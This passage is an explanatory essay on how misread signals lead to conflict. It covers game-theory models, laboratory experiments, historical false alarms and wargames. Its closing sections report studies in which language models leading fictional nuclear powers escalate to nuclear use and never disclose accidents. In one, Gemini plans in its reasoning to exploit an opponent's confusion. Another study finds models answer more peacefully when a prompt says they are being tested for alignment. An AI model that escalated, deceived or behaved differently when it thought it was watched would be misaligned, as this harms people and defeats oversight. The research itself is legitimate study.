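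The claim also depends on there being only a few kinds of state, which Baliga and Sjöström point out is why fear does not spread in Kydd's model when greedy states are rare. In the example with costs from 0 to 80, 90% of arms races are between two governments that would both have stayed unarmed if they had been sure of each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also object that when the same countries face each other repeatedly, tragic conflicts can be quite likely even if misperceptions are extremely rare.

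The matter is hard to settle from history. World War I is often cited as a war that began out of fear, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had aggressive aims to expand its territory and commerce.

### Pre-emptive attacks in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people attack out of fear when neither side has anything to gain. In their game, two strangers each had 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half the participants pressed. In another version, only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear. Just one in 26 of these players pressed it, so spite explains very few of the attacks.

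Fear of the other player was also reasonable. If both players are equally fast, someone who cares only about money should press whenever the other is more than 18% likely to press. Nearly half of the players pressed, so pressing was the better choice, even though everyone would have earned more if nobody had pressed.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the experiment with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen and could lose 500. Under the same assumption, pressing is worthwhile only if the other person is more than 33% likely to press. Only 19.3% pressed, so attackers lost money on average. The difference between the two experiments fits the theory, since people should attack less when being caught off guard does less damage. *Preemptive Strikes* also found that people attacked more when the risk of being attacked was higher,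 partly because they felt less hope.

Students in the 2017 experiment were no more likely to attack a member of another group than a member of their own. But the groups were based only on whether students preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, so the result is weak evidence about groups with a history of violence.

Nobody in these games could misread a peaceful act, so the games test mistrust but not misperception. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) comes closer to testing ambiguous acts, because in most versions of its game players could see each other arm without knowing why. The experiment paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, players earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for A$1. In any round, a player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. A player with more rockets than the other survived the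 strike, while the victim lost all past lottery earnings, 90% of future ones and the ability to strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. The instructions used neutral words such as "token" and "deactivate". Players who cared only about money, and knew that the other did too, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
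|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | A$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 | A$3.27 |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of those players struck immediately and four struck later. Fear does not explain all of these attacks, because three came in the last round, when the player who was ahead had nothing left to fear.

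When rockets were hidden, one player was ahead at some point in 16 pairs, but no player in those pairs struck. Players could not tell whether they would survive if they attacked, which seems to have held them back. Uncertainty about a rival's strength can prevent an attack, unlike uncertainty about its intentions, which can provoke one.

In the version with trade, players also bargained over A$7 in each round, and a strike ended the bargaining. Players launched strikes much less often than in the same game without trade, although they spent about as much on rockets.

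The two versions with a head start also offer some evidence on whether arming provokes an attack. In 12 pairs, the stronger player waited before striking, and in nine of these the weaker player had bought at least one rocket before the strike. But weaker players also bought rockets in at least 15 of the 28 pairs that stayed at peace. With so few pairs, the difference is only a hint that rockets bought for protection made an attack more likely.

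## Why does one misread act sometimes lead to lasting conflict?

Neighbours like North and South meet year after year, and what each does this year is evidence about its intentions next year, so one misread act can lead to more than one war. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this by repeating their game. They find that the conflict caused by one error can end quickly, last for ever or come and go, depending on who knows about the error and how long they remember it. They call it a *misunderstanding* when a country does not know how its neighbour has read its earlier acts.

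### The same game every year

North moves first in year 1, South moves first in year 2, and they keep alternating. The country that moves second sees a signal of the other's move and then chooses its own. Nobody observes this second move, so each country learns about its neighbour only from years when the neighbour moves first.

The payoffs are the same as before, with g = 0.5 and l = 1. Each country starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the other is always hostile, and it misreads a peaceful act as hostile 5% of the time (π = 0.05). A hostile act never looks peaceful, so a country that sees even one peaceful signal knows that its neighbour is normal.

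As in a single encounter, the country that moves first keeps the peace if its mistrust is below

(1 − π(1 + l)) / (1 − π(1 + l) + l)

which is 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. The country that moves second attacks if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other has just been hostile.

The model also assumes that each country cares only about the current year's payoff and that no country ever changes its type.

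### When both sides know about the error

Suppose both countries are normal. North keeps the peace in year 1 and South misreads this as an attack. South's belief that North is always hostile rises to 69%, so South responds with force and opens year 2 with another hostile act.

If the signal was public, North knows what South saw and expects even a normal South to be hostile in year 2. North therefore learns nothing new from the hostile act, and its mistrust stays at 10%. In year 3 North moves first again and keeps the peace. There is a 95% chance that South reads this correctly and learns that North is normal. If South misreads this act too, North tries again in year 5.

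Once each country has read the other correctly, both ignore false alarms, so the alarms do no more harm. Two normal countries reach this point within two years 90% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that they are certain to settle into peace eventually if initial mistrust is low enough for the first country to try peace.

### When only the reader knows

Now suppose that only South sees its signal of North's act. When South opens year 2 with hostility, North has to consider three explanations:

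| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| South is always hostile | 0.100 |
| South is normal but misread North's act in year 1 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| South is normal and peaceful, but North has misread South's act | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.043 |

North's belief that South is always hostile rises to 0.100 / 0.188, or 53%. This is above the 47% cutoff, so North starts year 3 with a hostile act. South expects this from any North that has seen a hostile act, so it learns nothing and remains 69% sure that North is always hostile. Neither country sees anything that would change its mind, so they fight every year from then on. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a *conflict trap*. With these numbers, two normal countries have a 5% chance of falling into it on their first encounter.

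An error in year 2 is less dangerous if South read North's first act correctly. South then knows that North is normal, so it acts peacefully whenever it moves first, even if North has become hostile. North will probably read one of these peaceful acts correctly before long.

A higher error rate can prevent the trap. If countries misread 8% of peaceful acts, South's hostility in year 2 makes North only 42% sure that South is always hostile. That is below the new cutoff of 46%, so North tries peace again in year 3. The trap is possible only if the error rate π is below about 6.6%. At 1%, the countries are much less likely to fall into it, but one hostile act from South makes North 85% sure that South is always hostile.

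The trap also depends on the countries' impatience. If North tried peace in year 3, it would lose 0.11 on average that year. But North thinks there is a 24% chance that South is a normal country that misread North's first act, and a peaceful gesture would almost certainly win such a neighbour over. Peace is worth 1 a year, so North would make the gesture if it cared about the following years as much as the present one. In a two-round game by Andrew Kydd, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise, normal countries that value the second round can keep the peace in both rounds, even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single-round game. The countries might also escape the trap if governments changed from time to time, because old evidence would then count for less.

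As evidence that distrust drives such spirals, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research on Croatian villages that could receive nationalist Serbian radio programmes meant for Serbs. Villages within range voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. This fits the idea that people can become hostile because of a message that was not meant for them, but it does not show that the hostility becomes permanent.

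### When each side remembers only the latest act

Groups in a long conflict often know what the other side did last but disagree about who started it. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models this with generations that each know only the other group's most recent act. The signals are again private, but a single error no longer leads to permanent conflict.

Suppose the generation that moves first in year 2 saw a hostile act in year 1. There had been only one chance for an error, so this generation is 69% sure that the other group is always hostile, and it attacks. A generation that sees a hostile act in year 2 is 53% sure, because there have been two chances for an error. After a hostile act in year 3, there have been three chances, and the generation that sees it is 44% sure. This is below the cutoff for attacking, so the generation that moves first in year 4 keeps the peace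 whatever it has seen.

In general, when a hostile act follows n chances for an error, the belief is

1 / (1 + 9 × (1 − (1 − π)ⁿ))

where 9 is the initial odds that the other group is normal. As n grows, the belief falls back towards the original 10%, because two normal groups would almost certainly have started fighting by accident at some point. Everyone understands that the groups try peace again in year 4. A hostile signal in that year therefore has only one chance of being an error, and a new conflict can begin.

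Rarer errors make each conflict last longer. At π = 1%, a hostile act is more convincing, and twelve years must pass before a generation will risk peace. The following table uses the same payoffs and counts a year as one of conflict if at least one side is hostile:

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Peace retried every | Years of conflict between two normal groups | Share of all conflicts that are between normal groups | The same share if groups meet only once |
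|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years | 9.7% | 29% | 18% |
| 1% | 12 years | 6.3% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 118 years | 5.7% | 20% | 0.4% |

Normal groups spend more than 5% of their years in conflict, no matter how rare errors become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this result to argue against Kydd's view that tragic conflicts are rare.

The groups in this model keep returning to peace without becoming any friendlier, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky see the same pattern in Colombia's recurrent civil wars. Real groups probably don't follow the model's regular schedule, which requires everyone to know exactly how long it has been since the last attempt at peace.

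### Tit-for-tat and its errors

Normal countries in the security dilemma want peace if they can trust each other. But trust is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where selfish players cooperate only if they expect defection to hurt them later. Cooperation therefore requires some retaliation, which makes errors harder to deal with.

The simplest form of retaliation is *tit-for-tat*, a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose Ann and Ben both follow it, and Ann defects by mistake. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until someone makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to make them both defect. If both defect, they continue to do so until there is a further mistake.

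If each move goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ) / 2

With an error rate of 1%, this chance falls to 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the chance still approaches 50% at any rate above zero. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) found that tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in any version of its game with errors. When cooperation was valuable enough, a player whose partner used tit-for-tat would have earned more by always cooperating.

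One remedy is generosity. A generous player still cooperates with some probability q after the partner defects. If both players do this, each cooperates in the long run with probability

(e + (1 − 2e)q) / (2e + (1 − 2e)q)

With an error rate of 1%, forgiving one defection in ten raises long-run cooperation from 50% to 92%, and forgiving one in three raises it to 97%. But forgiveness also rewards players who always defect. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b. If a player forgives defections with probability q and errors are rare, a partner who always defects gets qb per round on average, while one who cooperates gets b − c. For cooperation to be the better choice, q must therefore stay below 1 − c/b, which is 75% if b is four times c but only 33% if b is one and a half times c.

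Another remedy is contrition. If Ann defects by mistake and is contrite, she accepts Ben's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Ben then cooperates again, so the mistake disrupts two rounds instead of starting a long feud. But this requires Ann to know that she did something wrong. If she cooperated and Ben misread it, his retaliation looks unprovoked and she has nothing to be contrite about. Contrition therefore helps with mistaken actions, but not with the private misreadings that keep North and South in conflict. Generosity helps with both, because a generous player does not need to know who made the mistake.

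### Price wars that nobody deserves

Sometimes players should punish a bad signal even when they are sure nobody cheated. Suppose two firms agree to keep their prices high, which earns each 1 a month. Neither can see what the other charges, but both see the market price. Because demand varies, this price is low in 10% of months even if both firms keep to the agreement, but it is low in 50% of months if one secretly undercuts the other. Undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.4 that month. Each firm values profit next month at 90% of the same profit this month.

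The firms plan to start a price war after any month with a low price. They earn nothing during the war and return to high prices when it ends. If a war lasts two months, the value V of being in the agreement satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9² × V)

which gives V ≈ 8.5. Undercutting makes a war 40 percentage points more likely, and this costs the cheat 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) × 8.5 ≈ 0.58 on average. That is more than the 0.4 it gains, so neither firm cheats. With wars of only one month, the expected cost would be 0.33 and cheating would pay.

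When the price falls, each firm can work out that the other did not cheat, since it had no reason to. They fight anyway, for about one month in six over the long run. If they excused the low price, they would have to excuse it every time, and undercutting would become profitable. North and South fight because a signal has changed what they believe about each other, whereas the firms fight with their beliefs unchanged, to sustain an agreement that they can't monitor directly. Fudenberg and colleagues note that Edward Green and Robert Porter constructed equilibria with triggers of this kind in 1984. Such equilibria can leave the players better off than if they had never cooperated.

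The length of the punishment greatly affects the value of the agreement. If the two firms responded to the first low price with a permanent price war, the agreement would be worth only 5.3 to each of them instead of 8.5.

### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people handle such errors by having 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this error rate and learned when the computer reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

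The versions in which the partner received 8 points allow a comparison of error rates, based on each session's last four games:

| Error rate | Cooperation over all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the third column leniency and that in the last column forgiveness. Both were more common when the game included errors. Many players later said they had treated a first defection as an accident. This was enough to keep cooperation as high as in the game without errors when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, but cooperation was clearly lower when it reversed one in eight.

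Few players used tit-for-tat when there were errors. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before they retaliated. With a 1% error rate, a player defects by accident twice in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds, so waiting for a second defection prevents nearly all accidental feuds. The analysis also suggests that most of the leniency came from players who looked further back than the last round, not from random generosity. In the games with errors, only 33% of players used rules that depended on at most the last round, compared with 76% in games without errors from this and earlier experiments.

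Someone who defects every other round can exploit a lenient partner who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating, so in theory that lenient rule was not an equilibrium in any version of the game. Against the actual players, however, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in every version where cooperation could be an equilibrium. When the partner received only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium and earned the most, and people cooperated 32% of the time. People were therefore more lenient when cooperating earned more than defecting.

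Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

### Does it help to know that the other side misread you?

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) comes closest to testing the difference between public and private misreading. Its 206 participants, recruited at New York University, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Some players saw their partner's actual moves, while others saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. When the signals were public, both players saw both signals, so a player knew when her own move had been misreported. When they were private, each player saw only the signal about her partner's move.

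Theory suggests that cooperation should be hardest when signals are private. If Ann is certain that Ben is cooperating, any apparent defection must be an error, and she does better to ignore it than to retaliate and provoke him. But if she ignores every bad signal, Ben can cheat safely. Any equilibrium with cooperation therefore needs players to be somewhat unpredictable, so that a bad signal leaves doubt about what the partner has done.

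The players cooperated anyway. In the last four games of each session, they behaved as follows:

| What players saw | Cooperation over all rounds | Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a defection | Cooperated after defecting and seeing cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual moves | 46% | 41% | 22% |
| Public signals | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Private signals | 46% | 47% | 35% |

Players with public signals cooperated significantly more than those who saw the actual moves, despite having worse information. They were also more willing to overlook a defection and return to cooperation. Players with private signals cooperated 12 percentage points less than those with public signals. This difference is consistent with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model but was not statistically significant.

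About half the players with noisy signals, whether public or private, used lenient rules, compared with a third of those who saw the actual moves. An estimated 20% of players with private signals and 6% of those with public ones used rules that never return to cooperation once punishment has begun, though this gap could be due to chance. The published version by Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) likewise reports that players cooperated under all three conditions and used more lenient strategies when signals were noisy, which reduced the harm from the noise.

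So private misreading did not ruin cooperation in the laboratory, although it does in the conflict trap model. One likely reason is that each game would probably continue, which gave the players a motive to think ahead, while the countries in the model care only about the current year. Governments also rarely know how often they misread each other, whereas the players knew exactly how often signals were wrong, which made it easier to excuse a bad one.

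## What do real and simulated crises show about misread signals?

The players in these experiments knew exactly how often a signal was wrong. Officers watching a radar screen in a real crisis usually don't, and they may have only minutes to decide what they are seeing. In three well-documented cases, officers or their governments attacked because they misread the evidence. In two others, warning systems reported a nuclear attack and nobody fired back.

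### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in poor weather, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Their radar showed boats approaching and their sonar operators heard torpedoes. The naval magazine Proceedings (2010) describes two American pilots who saw gun flashes on the water, and other witnesses who believed the lights they saw came from fast boats.

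Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, warned that many of these reports now seemed doubtful and asked for a full evaluation before any further action. Washington also had intercepted North Vietnamese messages, which looked like a second source confirming the attack. According to an early history by the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, President Johnson relied mainly on these messages when he approached Congress. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same day, and Congress soon passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use military force in Southeast Asia.

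The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later reexamined the intercepts. According to NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), he concluded that the second attack never happened and that the agency presented its intercepts in a way that kept Johnson's officials from seeing the whole story. He argued that one crucial message was about salvaging boats damaged on 2 August. The intercepts could have corrected the ships' error, but the people who interpreted them already believed there had been an attack.

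Ambiguity was probably not the only cause. Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, calls the resolution a charter that Johnson had wanted, and a government that wants grounds for acting has less incentive to question them. North Vietnam had sent no boats to attack that night and regarded the air strikes as unprovoked.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew misinterpreted the data on the ship's computers. They concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet and took it for an Iranian F-14. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered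 the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

The airliner's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings seemed suspicious, but it was only weak evidence of a threat because most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought one officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

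The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, the head of the American armed forces, as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had *not* come to join the fight. So in the middle of a battle, an approaching aircraft counted as hostile until something showed otherwise. Without that evidence, the default is to fire, as it is for a country whose forces have standing orders to launch at the first alarm.

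The crew's errors also spread to Defense Department officials, who for weeks publicly described the plane as fast and descending and said it had sent a fighter's identification signals. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* reported growing doubts about all three claims. After the investigation, the Navy disciplined nobody but planned to change the ships' displays and test whether their operators were psychologically ready for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

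Iran called the shooting deliberate. Some historians think this belief helped persuade its leaders to accept a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, because they feared the United States was about to join the war. If so, the misreading helped lead Iran to back down instead of retaliating.

Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. Its military had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected American cruise missiles in reply. An air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had moved and then failed to realign its radar, so an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the required permission. An Iranian general said he had about ten seconds to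 decide. Iran at first denied responsibility, then admitted it three days later.

This account comes from Iran, which fired the missiles. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it considered the explanation incomplete and blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to airliners despite the danger that night.

### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

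On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a large Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

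The agreement between the screens meant very little because they all showed data from the same computers. One flock of geese can set off two radars in the same way. The stations, however, were a separate source. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the alert from the press and complained in a secret letter to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. Moscow had to consider how American forces might behave during the next false alarm.

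The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm before ground radar could confirm or disprove the launches. The usual explanation is that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. The United States did not know about the alarm at the time.

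Petrov later said that he distrusted the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The second reason is an argument about likelihood ratios. Suppose that on a given night there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an American attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a satellite fault. Based on the alarm alone, the odds of a real attack are 1 to 100. Now suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all faults would show that few. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and the odds of a real attack fall to 1 to 2,500. Petrov didn't have these numbers, and he admitted that he had never been certain.

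### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commands practised the steps for using nuclear weapons. During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness in response.

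In 1990, the US president's intelligence advisory board reviewed the episode. In its report, which the government released in 2015, the board concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared the exercise was cover for an attack. It criticised American analysts for dismissing the Soviet alarm as propaganda, and judged that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

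Historians including Simon Miles and Vojtech Mastny think this overstates the danger. They point out that Soviet intelligence followed NATO exercises closely and knew what this one was. They also note that the available Eastern European records contain no sign of preparations for an imminent war. Soviet officers abroad had orders to report signs of a coming nuclear attack, but some sent reports they did not believe.

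The Soviet Union might have put the aircraft on alert out of real fear or as a precaution during any large exercise, so the alert does not settle the question. Because many of the most relevant Soviet files remain closed, the lack of evidence of fear in the known records is stronger evidence against a panic across the whole Soviet leadership than against fear among a few senior officers. The evidence for a serious risk of war is therefore weaker than popular accounts suggest, but the American analysts also had little reason to be sure that the Soviet fear was a pretence.

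### Why did some people fire and others wait?

The five alarms differ in several ways that might explain what people did:

| Case | Time to decide | Separate check | Recent events | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | hours | intercepts, misread | attack two days earlier | president |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | under 4 minutes | radio calls, no answer | sea battle under way | ship's captain |
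| Ukraine 752, 2020 | about 10 seconds | no contact with command | missile strikes hours earlier | operator of one air defence unit |
| NORAD, 1979 | about 6 minutes | stations saw no missiles | no fighting | senior officers |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | minutes | radar, not yet available | airliner shot down weeks earlier | lieutenant colonel |

Lack of time probably contributed to the loss of both airliners. But Johnson had more time than anyone else and still ordered an attack, so time helps only if people use it to test the evidence. Rank doesn't explain who acted on false reports either, since a president acted on one and a lieutenant colonel discounted another.

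Prior expectation fits these cases better. All three attacks came within hours or days of real fighting with the same opponent, when a hostile act was more probable than usual. The fighting also changed how people interpreted unclear data, and they were wrong if they then treated that interpretation as new evidence. In 1983, relations were extremely tense, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, but he expected any real attack to look different from the one on his screen.

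A separate source clearly helped in 1979. In the other cases, the check was misleading, out of reach or too late.

The largest difference may be how much harm a mistake could have done. The three attacks were acts of limited force, whereas answering a false nuclear warning could have started a nuclear war. People should need much stronger evidence before risking that, so their restraint does not prove that they judged the evidence better. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited no matter what he told them.

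Five cases are too few to separate so many possible causes, and these five are well known because they were dramatic. According to a 1980 Senate report, the American warning system produced about 150 false alarms over eighteen months, and officers dismissed nearly all of them without much trouble. Including them in the sample would make restraint look far more routine.

The reasons people gave for waiting are also uncertain. Petrov explained his in interviews years later, when he knew he had been right and journalists were praising him. People judge decisions partly by how they turned out, so they may credit Petrov with more insight than he had and Rogers with less care than he took. Official records also have gaps. Hanyok's article appeared in a classified journal in 2001. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, cites a newspaper report that senior NSA officials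 resisted its release because they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

### Wargames with people

Wargames let researchers vary what the players know while keeping the crisis the same. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer described one such game, with 580 players, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some had a cyber weapon they could use against the other side's systems.

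Wargame teams that were unsure whether their own systems would work did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams sometimes gave lower commanders or automatic systems more authority to launch, which would make a future false alarm more dangerous. These results fit the rocket experiment, in which players who could not see their rival's strength rarely struck. But nobody dies in a wargame, so players' hesitation or boldness may not carry over to a real war.

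People may also behave differently when machines run more of a wargame. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites research by John Emery, who found that heavily automated wargames had led to nuclear use more often than those that relied on human judgment. He attributed this to computer models leaving out the non-material harm of war, while human players felt the weight of their decisions.

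### Language models as leaders

Rivera and colleagues gave all the decisions to language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting situations, one of them neutral. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. Their countries often fell into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to a summary of the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

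The countries learned of each other's actions after every turn, and the game contained no deliberate false alarms or accidents. Its arms races are therefore closer to a test of mistrust than of misperception.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added accidents to simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and neither side chose any of the eight available concessions.

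Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. That side learned that the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action.

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an act had been unintended. Opponents regularly took accidents as evidence of bad character or aggressive plans. After one accident by Claude, Gemini treated the act in its written reasoning as proof that Claude would break international norms to avoid looking weak. In two games, accidents turned GPT-5.2's nuclear threats or limited strikes into all-out nuclear war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

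According to Payne's figures, sides went well beyond their announced intentions in about 105 of some 650 moves across all the games. If every accident looked like a jump of this kind, then roughly 44% of the jumps were accidental if the 105 include accidents, or 30% if they count only what the models chose. A jump was still more likely to be deliberate, but an opponent that gave no weight to accidents was making a serious error.

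The silence about accidents is easier to explain. A country that had escalated on purpose could also claim an accident, so an honest admission might not have convinced anyone. The models' written reasoning also includes plans to exploit the confusion. After one of its own accidents, Gemini wrote that it would secure its gains by using the opponent's new impression that it was reckless.

A history of restraint also misled opponents. In one game limited to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. On turn 19, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini gave too much weight to GPT-5.2's past moves and too little to the approaching deadline, which made those moves weaker evidence of what it would do next. Across the tournament, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was much higher in games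 with a deadline than in open-ended ones.

### How much depends on the prompt and the rules?

Escalation was often the better move under the rules of Payne's game. The side that took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory with no guaranteed benefit. In one scenario, both leaders were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that the side that struck first would probably survive. A model that attacks after such a briefing may simply be following its incentives.

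Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that each model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently in identical conditions. In the first-strike scenario, for example, Claude reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war Claude hoped to avoid. Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions. Gemini, playing a different opponent, chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. These differences show that the prompt did not dictate every choice, but it may still have affected how aggressive the models were on average.

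The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. He also accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern.

Later work shows that such results are sensitive to wording. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including newer ones from all three companies in Payne's study, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Each model answered each scenario ten times with the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it. Average willingness was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect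 for 12 models with it. A model's behaviour in a crisis game may therefore depend partly on whether the prompt makes the game look like a safety test.

The language of the prompt can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A model can give different answers to the same question. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 responses from eight models to 151 scenarios, which experts wrote so that the right choice was unclear. Each model saw each version of a scenario five times, with the options in random order. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across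 models, and for seven of the eight it was highest when the model advised North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised this share for three models. A government that asked a model only once for advice on an ambiguous crisis could therefore mistake a chance answer for a firm judgment.

It is also unclear how the models compare with people. In a study Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive and did not adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent. But that game had no nuclear options, and no people played Payne's game, so his high rate of nuclear use has no human baseline. States have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but that record isn't directly comparable because no state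 has been through hundreds of turns of simulated crisis under rules that reward escalation.

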